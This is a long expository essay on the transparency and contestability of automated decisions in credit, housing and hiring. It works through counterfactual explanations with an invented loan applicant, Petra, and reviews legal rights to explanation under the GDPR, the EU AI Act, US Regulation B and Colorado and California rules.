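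An organisation can also prove some properties of a rule while keeping the rule secret, for instance that a credit score would be the same if the applicant's gender were changed. But a rule can pass that test and still disadvantage women. An employer's software might favour people who stay in jobs for a long time, which counts against women who have left work to have children. Somebody has to decide whether that is unfair before a programmer can specify a property to prove.

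Replying to Kroll and colleagues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) argued that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. Kroll and colleagues had also written that questions of fairness should always remain open to review after the fact, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Their method is best at giving a court reliable evidence of what happened, which the court still has to judge.

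Designers have to build these tools in from the start because they cannot add them to a badly designed system later. An organisation with something to hide has little reason to adopt them voluntarily. Kroll and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require the tools, or require organisations that do not use them to show their code and data at least to the courts.

### When is secrecy justified?

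Organisations usually defend secrecy by arguing that disclosure would let people game the system, let competitors copy it, or expose other people's private data. All of these can be true. If a tax authority published the warning signs it looks for, cheats would avoid them. But an organisation could also use the same arguments to hide embarrassing faults in its system.

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) analyse opacity as a conflict between an agent, who acts on someone else's behalf, and a principal, whose interests the agent is supposed to serve. They regard public bodies and some private companies as agents of the public when they make automated decisions. If the agent alone decides what the principal may see, it can hide poor work as easily as legitimate secrets.

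They argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only under four conditions. The system has to rely on an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to measure. People have to be able to change that characteristic, and the change has to be worth the effort and expense. It also has to improve their result without making them more deserving of it. A tenant cannot game an old eviction, because she cannot undo it. If she learns that credit card debt lowers her score and pays it off, she may have become a safer tenant. All four conditions hold, however, when a tax cheat learns that round numbers attract auditors and starts claiming £4,987 instead of £5,000.

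Trade secrecy is supposed to let innovators recover their investment before rivals copy them. Cofone and Strandburg see no need for it when a public body builds its own system, and little need when it pays a company for a custom design, since the contract can cover development costs. The case for secrecy is stronger when a company sells a product to many customers, as SafeRent does. The law normally limits trade secrets by letting competitors work out how a product functions, but they may find this nearly impossible with a decision system, so the secret can last much longer than the investment justifies.

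Cofone and Strandburg would first require companies to disclose how often a system is wrong, in which direction, and for which groups, which is information of little use to cheats or competitors. Suppose a tenant score rejects 200 of every 1,000 applicants who would have paid their rent, but accepts only 20 of every 1,000 who would not. That suits a landlord, who loses money on unpaid rent but can usually find another tenant. Under their proposal, errors this lopsided, or a large gap between social groups, would create a presumption that the company must disclose more, which it could rebut by justifying the pattern.

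Nobody finds out whether a rejected tenant would have paid, so the figure of 200 would be the company's estimate of its own mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg make a legal argument and do not measure how often organisations use secrecy as a cover, but their argument does not require most organisations to be dishonest. Outsiders usually cannot tell an honest claim of secrecy from a dishonest one without seeing more, which is a good reason not to accept such claims at face value.

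Privacy is a harder objection because the data needed to understand a system often belong to other people. Facebook's News Feed, for example, chooses posts for one user partly by comparing that user with others. In the remarks for Data & Society, boyd observed that outsiders would learn nothing from the algorithm without the data, and that handing over the data would violate users' privacy.

Heald, who cautiously supports transparency, adds that officials sometimes need to change their minds in private before they defend a decision in public. People who expect disclosure may also adapt to it in unhelpful ways. For example, some British universities have destroyed exam papers soon after the examiners' meeting to frustrate freedom of information requests.

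### Access for a few

Defenders of transparency can reply that most of these objections are to public disclosure. An auditor can examine the tax authority's warning signs without telling taxpayers, or a lender's formula without telling its rivals. Cofone and Strandburg recommend giving different audiences different information, in stages if necessary. For example, the public might receive error rates, while an auditor bound by confidentiality sees the design and the training data. Kroll and colleagues point out that judges already seal juvenile records and limit the disclosure of classified evidence, and that they can appoint technical experts to help them.

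Inside access also improves examinations. An outsider could send a lender pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and discover that women get worse terms, but wouldn't learn why. An examiner who can see how the system works can identify which inputs are likely to change the result and test those.

Disclosing a system only to an examiner addresses worries about gaming and trade secrets well, but it addresses privacy only partly, since the examiner still sees personal data. It is less effective at providing a critical audience, because everyone else has to trust an examiner who may share the discloser's assumptions, as the reviewers of Pensim2 probably did. The examiner's findings still have to reach a forum that can order a correction.

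## What can a person do with an explanation of a decision?

An examiner with inside access can look for faults across thousands of decisions. A rejected loan applicant has only the decision on her own application and, if she is lucky, an explanation of it. Whether the explanation helps depends on what she is trying to do.

Consider an invented applicant called Petra. Her lender's system estimates the chance that she will repay a loan, and approves her if the estimate is above 0.80. It uses this formula:

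estimated chance of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + 0.1 × (income in thousands of euros)

A higher income raises z, and the fraction turns z into a number between 0 and 1. The lender has recorded Petra's income as €40,000, which makes z equal to 1 and the estimate 0.73, so the system refuses her. An income of €44,000 would raise the estimate to just over 0.80, and the system would approve her. Petra actually earns €45,000, which would give 0.82, but she does not know what the lender has on file.

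### Justification, recourse and contestation

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes three purposes that an explanation can serve. One is justification, which concerns the system as a whole. The lender has to show that its formula predicts repayment reliably and that it is legitimate to judge people by their income. Much of the evidence is statistical, so experts have to produce and check it, and Petra can only expect an assurance that they have done so competently.

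Recourse and contestation, the two options that Mary Louis had, both concern a decision about one person. Someone seeking recourse accepts the refusal as correct, while someone contesting it believes that something went wrong. To contest her refusal, Petra has to find the error herself, and the lender may prefer that she not find it.

A person who confuses the two can waste a lot of time. If Petra assumes the refusal was correct, she might spend a year looking for a better-paid job when she only needed a payslip.

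### Finding the nearest approval

The Finnish tribunal gave a counterfactual explanation when it noted that a man would have got his loan if he had been a woman. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give a more practical example, in which a lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000 and would have approved it if she earned £45,000. They hoped such statements could help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time. The lender would not have to publish its model or explain its inner workings, which may involve millions of numbers.

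A computer can find the statement by solving this problem:

minimise over x′, and maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

x is Petra's recorded data, and x′ is the altered version the computer searches for. f(x′) is the system's estimate for the altered version, and y′ is the estimate she needs, 0.80. The first term penalizes any gap between f(x′) and y′, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The second term, d, measures how far the altered data are from the recorded data. The computer solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until f(x′) is close enough to y′. It is looking for the smallest change to the data that produces the estimate Petra needs.

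"Smallest" depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest:

d(x, x′) = the sum, over every variable k, of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical person is from the middle value of that variable. Dividing by it keeps €1 of income and one year of age from counting as equally large changes. Measuring change this way also tends to give results that alter only a few variables, which makes them easier to explain.

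Suppose that the MAD for income is €10,000. If λ is 1, the penalty is about 0.005 for leaving Petra's income at €40,000 and 0.39 for raising it to €43,900, where the estimate reaches 0.80, so the computer leaves it unchanged. If λ is 1,000, the penalty for leaving it unchanged is about 4.8, so the computer raises it most of the way to €43,900. As λ grows further, the answer approaches €43,900, and rounding up to the next thousand gives €44,000.

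Wachter and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and their race. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. When they used a distance measure that ignored how widely each variable ranges, the method produced a previous grade average of −1.6 for one student. When they restricted race to one of two values, the method always changed Black students' race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged cannot show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

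The nearest change may also be useless for recourse. Huang and Grote give the example of telling a rejected job applicant that she would have got an interview if she were three years younger. Even a possible change can have side effects. Petra might raise her income by changing jobs, but a lender that also counted years with the same employer could then score her lower. The lender might also replace its formula before she reapplied. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve an applicant who met the stated condition within a certain time.

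### Would Petra discover the wrong income?

Suppose the lender tells Petra, accurately, that it would have approved her if she had earned €4,000 more. She will probably assume it knows her real income, conclude that she needs to earn €49,000, and ask for a pay rise.

If the lender instead mentions €44,000, she can notice that she already earns more than that, but she cannot tell whether the lender has the wrong figure or defines income differently, perhaps by leaving out overtime. She needs to know that the lender recorded her income as €40,000. The first half of the example from Wachter and colleagues does give the recorded income, which is more useful for finding a data error than the counterfactual that follows it.

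The counterfactual narrows the search. Wachter and colleagues point out that without it, a person may have to check tens of thousands of items for mistakes. But the smallest change that would reverse the decision may not involve the item that is wrong. If the formula also used Petra's debts, the lender might have told her to pay off a credit card, and she would have had no particular reason to check her income.

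### Three standards for the same decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out more precisely what it means for a decision like Petra's to be wrong. It compares the lender's actual decision with two others the lender could have reached.

The normatively correct decision is the one that fits the fact the lender cares about. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so it should approve Petra if she will in fact repay. It cannot know this in advance and has to work with probabilities. The epistemically correct decision, "epistemic" meaning to do with knowledge, is the one that the lender would reach if it knew Petra's true details and the true chance of repayment for people like her. In symbols, it approves if

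p(x) > τ

where x is her true data, p(x) is the true chance and τ is the lender's cut-off, here 0.80. The actual decision uses the model's estimate and the recorded data, and either can be wrong.

| Decision | What it depends on | Petra's case |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Whether she will repay | Nobody knows yet |
| Epistemically correct | The true chance of repayment, given her true details | Approval, if the formula is accurate: 0.82 at €45,000 |
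| Actual | The model's estimate, given the recorded details | Refusal: 0.73 at €40,000 |

Freiesleben and colleagues use "normatively correct" to mean consistent with the lender's own principles, which may not be morally right. They chose this standard because they expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court. A lender will find it awkward to reject an argument based on its own rules. However, their framework offers little to someone who thinks the rules are unfair, for instance because 0.80 is too strict. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but leave those grounds to other researchers.

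### Why explanations show only an error somewhere nearby

People often judge an explanation by comparing it with common sense. Most of us expect that similar applicants will get similar decisions and that asking for a bigger loan won't improve anyone's chances. If an explanation conflicts with such an expectation, the system may have made a mistake.

Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, and looked for the refused application that needed the smallest change to be approved. The tree refused one applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the application if the amount had been 38 higher, at 1,382.

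They also tried LIME, which approximates a model near one case with a simple weighted sum to show which way each variable pushes the result. It too indicated that asking for more money helped this applicant.

The two decisions are clearly odd together, but the applicant still cannot show that the refusal was wrong. Perhaps the tree should have approved both amounts, or refused both. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general point with an artificial model that should approve only people with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It correctly refuses someone with a 20% chance, but wrongly approves people with just over 25%. The person with a 20% chance can point to a very similar person whom the model approved, but the model's error was approving that other person.

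Anchors is a method that finds conditions under which a model nearly always gives the same decision. A rejected loan applicant might know a good reason why some people who meet those conditions deserve a loan. That would show that the model is wrong about someone like her, but it could still be right about her.

Sometimes there is no error. Petra's lender refuses people on €43,000 and approves people on €44,000. Any system with a cut-off will treat some almost identical people differently, however accurate it is.

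The German example shows that such conflicts can happen, but not that they are common. The researchers deliberately let the tree grow without limit, and its predictions were right only 68% of the time. Since 70% of the applicants in the dataset were good risks, a lender who approved everyone would have been right slightly more often.

Expecting an explanation to reverse a decision may also be asking too much. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and they think contestability requires only the second. By that standard, the applicant who could have got a loan by asking for 38 more has a reasonable case for a review. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error could be a starting point, but consider it a weak signal because most models make errors somewhere.

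Lawyers do not seem to agree on how far counterfactuals help. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed nine legal experts different explanations of an invented loan refusal, including two types of counterfactual. Six experts assessed the first type, a table of altered applications that the system would have approved. A small majority considered it suitable for contesting the decision, but most of the six thought it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One said that a customer could use it to verify her data, while another thought it would please customers but could not see how it would help anyone assess discrimination. Four experts assessed the second type, which stated the counterfactual as a rule, and as many called it unsuitable for contesting the decision as were undecided. The group was very small, but its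 doubts are consistent with the law student experiment, in which a counterfactual could reveal discrimination but could not rule it out.

### Three kinds of evidence for a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is evidence that the system used wrong data. If Petra can prove that she earns €45,000, and the lender's system approves people on €45,000, then the lender should approve her. This argument assumes that the system is accurate, but the lender can hardly dispute that without casting doubt on all its other decisions. Petra needs the recorded figure, a payslip and some way to find out what the system would have decided with the correct figure.

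The second kind, which researchers call predictive multiplicity, is disagreement about particular people between models that are equally accurate overall. It can arise because developers make many choices when they train a model, some of them arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process.

Suppose now that Petra's income really is €40,000. The lender trains 100 models by the same process, and all perform about equally well on past loans. Seventy would refuse Petra and 30 would approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, if her data are correct,

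chance that a model from this process is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the two shares

which here is 30%. The reasoning is simple. If the correct decision is approval, 70 of the models are wrong, and if it is refusal, 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about Petra, whichever decision is correct.

This seems a better reason to review the refusal than to reverse it. Most of the models still refuse her, and even a 50-50 split would show only that the result depended on luck. Agreement among the models would not show that the refusal was right either, since 100 models trained on the same misleading data could all make the same mistake.

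The third kind of evidence is relevant facts that the system ignored. Suppose Petra earns €40,000 but has enough savings to cover two years of repayments. If 90% of people with her income and savings repay their loans, the lender should approve her by its own cut-off. Freiesleben and colleagues compare her to a student who is accused of cheating and shows the professor early drafts and handwritten notes. Since nobody can observe in advance whether Petra will repay, such facts are often the best evidence she can offer that the refusal was normatively wrong.

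But the lender may not know that the figure is 90%, because its formula doesn't include savings. Petra would have to persuade an employee that her savings make enough of a difference. Applicants also tend to mention only the facts that help them, so a lender cannot simply accept everything they send.

Freiesleben and colleagues support their argument with a theorem that a lender making the best possible predictions will never increase its expected number of wrong decisions by considering more facts. This is true if the lender requires a 50% chance of repayment, but it can fail if the lender requires 80%. For example, 200 applicants might look the same on income and have, on average, an 85% chance of repaying. A lender with the 80% cut-off approves them all, and 30 default. It then learns from their savings that 100 of them have a 75% chance and the other 100 have a 95% chance. It refuses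 the first group, 75 of whom would have repaid, and approves the second, five of whom default, so its mistakes rise from 30 to 80.

The lender still loses less overall if a default costs it four times as much as losing a good customer, which is the ratio that makes 0.80 a sensible cut-off. Counting each default as four and each lost good customer as one, its losses fall from 120 to 95. So the extra information about savings could help Petra, but a lender that collected it from everyone might turn away more people who would have repaid.

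### What can go wrong, and what would reveal it

Huang and Grote instead start with the ways a decision can fail and ask whether a counterfactual explanation would expose each one.

The first case is discrimination. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs with employers that used personality tests, and a lawsuit followed his rejection. Knowing that a better test score would have got him an interview would have helped his case, but he would still have had to show that his illness caused the low score and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from his previous jobs suggested that his illness had not affected his performance. Another applicant with the same score, who would also have got an interview with a better one, might have had no such reports.

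The counterfactual that is most useful for contesting a decision is often useless for recourse. People can contest a decision that depended on their race or sex because neither should have mattered, but they cannot be expected to change their race or sex. A company that automatically reports the smallest change that would have altered its decision might tell an applicant to get another year of experience, without mentioning that he would also have got the job if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if it is not the smallest change. A company that chooses which counterfactuals to reveal can pick the ones least likely to cause it trouble.

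Reporting how every combination of changes to a person's characteristics would affect a decision quickly becomes impractical. A woman who is not white might find that changing only her race or only her sex would not have got her an interview, but that changing both would have. There are three combinations to test with two characteristics and 1,023 with ten, even if each characteristic has only one alternative.

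In the second case, a pattern is generally sound but does not apply to a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital system that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient because vegan diets often contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He could learn from a counterfactual explanation that his diet changed the prediction, but he would need to know some medicine to recognise the mistake.

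Huang and Grote's third case is similar to Petra's. A bank refuses a mortgage because an applicant's recorded debts are too high for her income, but the record is out of date or contains a clerical error. The right counterfactual could reveal the mistake, but nobody knows in advance which one that is. Huang and Grote think it would be easier for the bank to ask her whether its records are correct.

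### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose their own counterfactuals and test a limited number of them on the system. Behm could have asked about his personality test and then about his race, without relying on the employer to pick a useful question. Freiesleben and colleagues also want to let people try different inputs.

If Petra enters her true details in a query and the system approves them, the lender must have something different on file. She would know immediately that the mistake was in her income if the formula used nothing else, but with 50 variables she would need more queries or a copy of her file to find it. For this test to work, the lender would have to keep the version of the model that refused her, because a newer one might give a different answer.

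The number of queries has to be limited partly because people could use them to reconstruct the model or infer private information. Two queries would be enough to reconstruct the model in Petra's case. If the lender told her the estimates for €40,000 and €45,000 were 0.73 and 0.82, anyone who knew the general form of the formula could work out that it uses approximately −3 and 0.1. The lender could reveal less by answering only "approve" or "refuse", but then Petra would not learn how close she was to approval. Huang and Grote also worry that privileged applicants would be better at using what they learned to game the system.

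A person with only five queries also has to know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare this with visiting a doctor about a headache, where the patient knows her own life but may not realise which part matters. They suggest that case workers who understand the system, the law and previous cases could help people choose their questions. This is plausible, given that Monica Douglas's first appeal against her rental refusal failed and the one she wrote with a local housing group succeeded. But case workers are much more expensive than sending everyone an automatic sentence about their income.

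### Who would produce the evidence, and would a lender accept it?

Petra can supply a payslip or a bank statement. Only the lender can tell her what it has on file, and probably only the lender has the data to train 100 comparable models. It would also decide which models count as comparable, so it could choose models that mostly reproduce its original decision. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend selecting the models at random and without regard to the applicant's details, but somebody would have to check that the lender had done this.

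They assume that the lender and a creditworthy applicant want the same thing, since the lender would like to make good loans. In a borderline case, it may hardly care. Suppose that the lender earns €500 when a borrower repays and loses €2,000 when she does not, which makes 0.80 the break-even point. With her income corrected to €45,000, Petra's loan has an expected profit of

0.8176 × €500 − 0.1824 × €2,000 ≈ €44

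This might not cover an hour of an employee's time. If she earned €60,000, the expected profit would be about €381 and the lender would have much more reason to investigate. Reviewing the case of someone just above the cut-off can therefore cost the lender more than it would earn, even if that person is right by the lender's own standard.

Some companies may reject good evidence even when checking it takes almost no effort. Mary Louis offered references for 16 years of rent payments, the kind of overlooked fact that Freiesleben and colleagues have in mind, but the management company replied that it did not accept appeals. This is only one case, and neither paper has data on how lenders respond. The legal experts whom State and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether explanations create a conflict of interest between a bank and its customers. The bank in their study was fictional and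 gave truthful explanations voluntarily, so the study cannot show what a real bank would do.

Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict. Wachter and colleagues do not settle who would pay for a service that answers people's queries. Huang and Grote do not say how much cost is tolerable, but they argue that leaving everything to expert assessments instead would take away people's ability to act for themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that if an organisation cannot give people enough support to contest its decisions, it should perhaps not automate them.

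The simplest remedy for Petra's problem is the one Huang and Grote recommend for data errors. The lender could show her the recorded income before it decides and ask whether it is correct. She would change 40 to 45, send a payslip and get her loan without needing an explanation. The same check would not have helped Louis if SafeRent's records about her were accurate, because her complaint was about what the score left out.

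## What information does the law give people after an automated decision?

A lender that shows applicants its records before deciding usually does so by choice, and many lenders have little reason to. Legislatures have mostly tried to help people by requiring organisations to explain decisions after making them. Scholars disagree about whether a legal right to such an explanation is worth having.

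### A right to an explanation, for and against

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to rate its schoolteachers and help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) uses the case to argue that people need reasons in order to act on their own behalf.

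Vredenburgh calls this ability informed self-advocacy. A teacher might want to argue that the rating rules are bad, find out how to get a better rating next year, or show that the city applied the rules wrongly to her. She can't do any of these without knowing the rules. Vredenburgh thinks the interest in self-advocacy is strong enough to justify a right wherever an institution, including some private companies, has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it.

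The explanation she has in mind includes more than a counterfactual. Suppose an employer tells applicants that it rejected them because of their credit scores. They probably don't know that the employer treats credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the scores are a doubtful sign of it. To object effectively, they need to know why the employer uses the scores.

Kyle Behm's family filed a discrimination complaint without any explanation of the decision. They knew only that he had got the lowest score on a personality test, which a friend had told him. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh doubts that most other applicants would have filed a complaint on the same evidence.

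A harder objection is that a simple explanation may leave out whatever went wrong, a detailed one may be useless to anyone but an expert, and writing a different one for each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh answers that people are owed only a general description of the rules and the reasons for them, with free experts to help. She gives the example of an Australian government algorithm that accused welfare claimants of owing money after spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. If a claimant earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the algorithm would assume she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the benefits she received while out of work would look like overpayments. She could spot that mistake from a one-sentence description of the method.

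Explaining the rule behind a decision works well when the rule is simple and is itself at fault. For complex models, Vredenburgh relies on techniques that approximate the model with a simpler set of rules, which she considers inexpensive. But an approximation can be accurate for most people and wrong about the person who is complaining.

The philosophy paper *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, even when a bureaucracy has made a specific decision about them.

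Edwards and Veale raised more practical doubts in *Slave to the Algorithm*. They feared that looking for a right to an explanation in European data protection law was "at best distracting". At worst, it would encourage a "transparency fallacy", the belief that giving people information gives them control, when most lack the time and expertise to use that information. They also found the law unclear about when the right applied, and doubted that computer scientists could produce the kind of explanation the law required. They had more hope for other parts of the same law, such as the duty to assess a risky system's impact before using it.

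Vredenburgh mostly asks what institutions owe people, while Edwards and Veale ask what people would manage to do with it. Vredenburgh's free experts could do much to help people use what they are owed, but somebody has to pay the experts. The nearest equivalent in Europe is probably the national data protection authority, which handles complaints free of charge.

### Ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes what followed.

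CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her an explanation under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15 lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them and, for certain automated decisions, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more.

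The company lost in October 2019. It had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The Federal Administrative Court found that this information did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score.

That judgment was final and enforceable, and the City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing it. The city decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already met its obligation, even though the company had provided no further information since losing. CK had to sue again to get the judgment enforced.

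The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company should hand over. The expert's list included:

- the personal data the company had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company had given CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores Dun & Bradstreet had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. She had good reason to check, because the information the company had sent her showed very good credit standing, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

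In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice how much the GDPR required. The answer came three years later.

### What the company has to explain

The right to an explanation under Article 15 is tied to Article 22, which restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A scoring company could try to avoid both articles by saying that its customer made the decision, as SafeRent said of landlords. The Court of Justice addressed this argument in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives the score draws strongly on it. CK's case was on hold for more than a year because of the SCHUFA proceedings.

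In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The right is mainly meant to let them give their side and contest the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. It cannot refuse on the grounds that the system is complicated.

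Sending a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to give CK a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

The judgment is quite helpful for Petra, whose lender had recorded her income as €40,000 instead of €45,000. Sending her the formula with e^(−z) in it would not have explained anything. If the lender told her that an extra €4,000 of income would have changed the result, that might count as an explanation, though it would not reveal the error. But the court pointed out that Article 15 also gives people a separate right to see their data so that they can check whether it is correct. If Petra asked for both the explanation and her data, she would find the incorrect €40,000 figure.

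The judgment is less helpful to someone who suspects that the explanation is false. The expert wanted CK to have the formula so that she could verify what the company told her, while the Court of Justice mainly wanted her to understand it. These aims can conflict, because a short, clear explanation is hard to check, and a formula, which is easier to check, is hard to read without a statistician's help. The court did say that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the good result it had reported to CK differed from the one it had used against her, but CK could raise that point only because the contradiction was so blatant.

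The court ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court. That body weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever access would compromise a trade secret. This is close to what Cofone and Strandburg wanted, because the company no longer judges its own claim to secrecy. The arrangement depends on somebody bringing a case, and on a regulator or judge who can understand the material.

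The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not settle the dispute itself (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025), so the case went back to Vienna, more than five years after CK had won a final judgment. Even a perfect explanation would not have given her the phone contract. Her case is a discouraging example of what can happen to someone who does everything the law requires, though one case does not show what people usually obtain. Most would surely have given up much earlier over €10 a month.

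### The AI Act's version

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

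Unlike Article 22, Article 86 can apply even when software did not make the decision alone. An employer could not avoid it simply because a manager had read the system's recommendation before rejecting someone. However, the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, including the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but anyone who invokes it before the delayed rules apply could face an argument over whether it covers the system in question.

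### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a rule called Regulation B have required American lenders to give reasons for turning down an application. The lender must generally notify the applicant within 30 days. It must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The duty applies whether a person, a simple scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

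Regulation B also bars a lender from explaining a denial just by saying that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. Mary Louis received almost exactly the second explanation when she learned that she had scored 324 and needed 443. But Regulation B did not help her because she was applying for an apartment, not credit.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued two circulars on how this duty applies to complex algorithms. The first, in 2022, said that a lender cannot use an algorithm so complicated that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. The second, in 2023, addressed lenders that pick the nearest reason from the regulator's sample form. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague a reason.

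A regulator can withdraw guidance much more easily than Congress can repeal an act, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on either circular. The circulars mattered mainly because the bureau used them to tell lenders that complexity did not excuse them from this duty.

A specific reason can still be uninformative. If an American lender truthfully told Petra that it had refused her because her income was too low, she still would not learn about the lender's error.

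### Colorado and California

Two American states have rules due to apply from 1 January 2027 that cover much more than credit. One is Colorado, where a 2024 act would have required companies to prevent discrimination by algorithms. That act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and a federal judge paused its enforcement in April 2026. The Colorado General Assembly then replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which dropped the duties at the centre of the lawsuit, according to the National Law Review. The new law does less than the 2024 act to regulate directly how systems treat people, and relies more on telling people about those systems.

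California's rules implement its existing consumer privacy law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two states, and the main differences are these:

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue |
| Which systems | Those whose output materially influences a decision | Those that decide without real human involvement |
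| Which decisions | Jobs, housing, lending, education, health care, insurance, essential public services | The same, without insurance or public services |
| Notice before use | A statement that the organisation uses such a system; a prominent public posting is enough | How the system works, how to opt out and what happens then |
| Explanation afterwards | Sent within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Available under a right of access |
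| Correction | Wrong personal data, but not scores or predictions | Through the general privacy law, not these rules |
| Opt-out | None in this act | Yes, unless the business offers a human appeal or another exception applies |
| Human review | After an adverse outcome, if "commercially reasonable" | An appeal, if the business offers one in place of the opt-out |

Both states make many exceptions. Colorado's act, for example, does not cover fraud prevention or most decisions by health-care organisations subject to federal privacy law. California lets a business refuse an opt-out from a system it uses only to assess applicants' ability for hiring or admission, if the system works and does not unlawfully discriminate.

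The most important difference between the laws is how they treat an employee who reviews the software's result before a decision is made. Suppose someone at Petra's lender looks at every score before sending a refusal. If he just copies the result, California's rules apply. If he understands the score, considers the other information and has authority to disagree, the rules don't apply, and Petra loses the notice, the explanation and the opt-out. In theory she needs them less because a person has already examined her case properly, but she has no way of knowing whether he did.

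Colorado covers both kinds of employee as long as the score affected the outcome. The state's attorney general has been drafting rules on how to determine whether it did, and an interim version presumed that a score had influenced a decision if the reviewer saw it and the result agreed with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this treats a reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as if he had followed the score. That can certainly happen, but it seems right to put the burden of proof on the lender, because only the lender has evidence of what its reviewer did and the draft let it use that evidence to rebut the presumption.

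### Colorado's unfinished rules

Colorado's act requires a company to describe the decision and the system's role in it, but does not clearly require the company to give reasons. The requirement to give reasons comes from the attorney general's rules. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office filed its first draft on 11 August 2026. An interim draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October. The act requires the office to adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, and these could differ from either draft.

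The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require companies to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. As under Regulation B, "internal standards" would not count as a reason. Companies would also have to disclose any score they relied on, anything they inferred about the person, and the data they inferred it from. In the draft's example, a tenant has to pay a bigger deposit because a system scored her risk of property damage at 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score.

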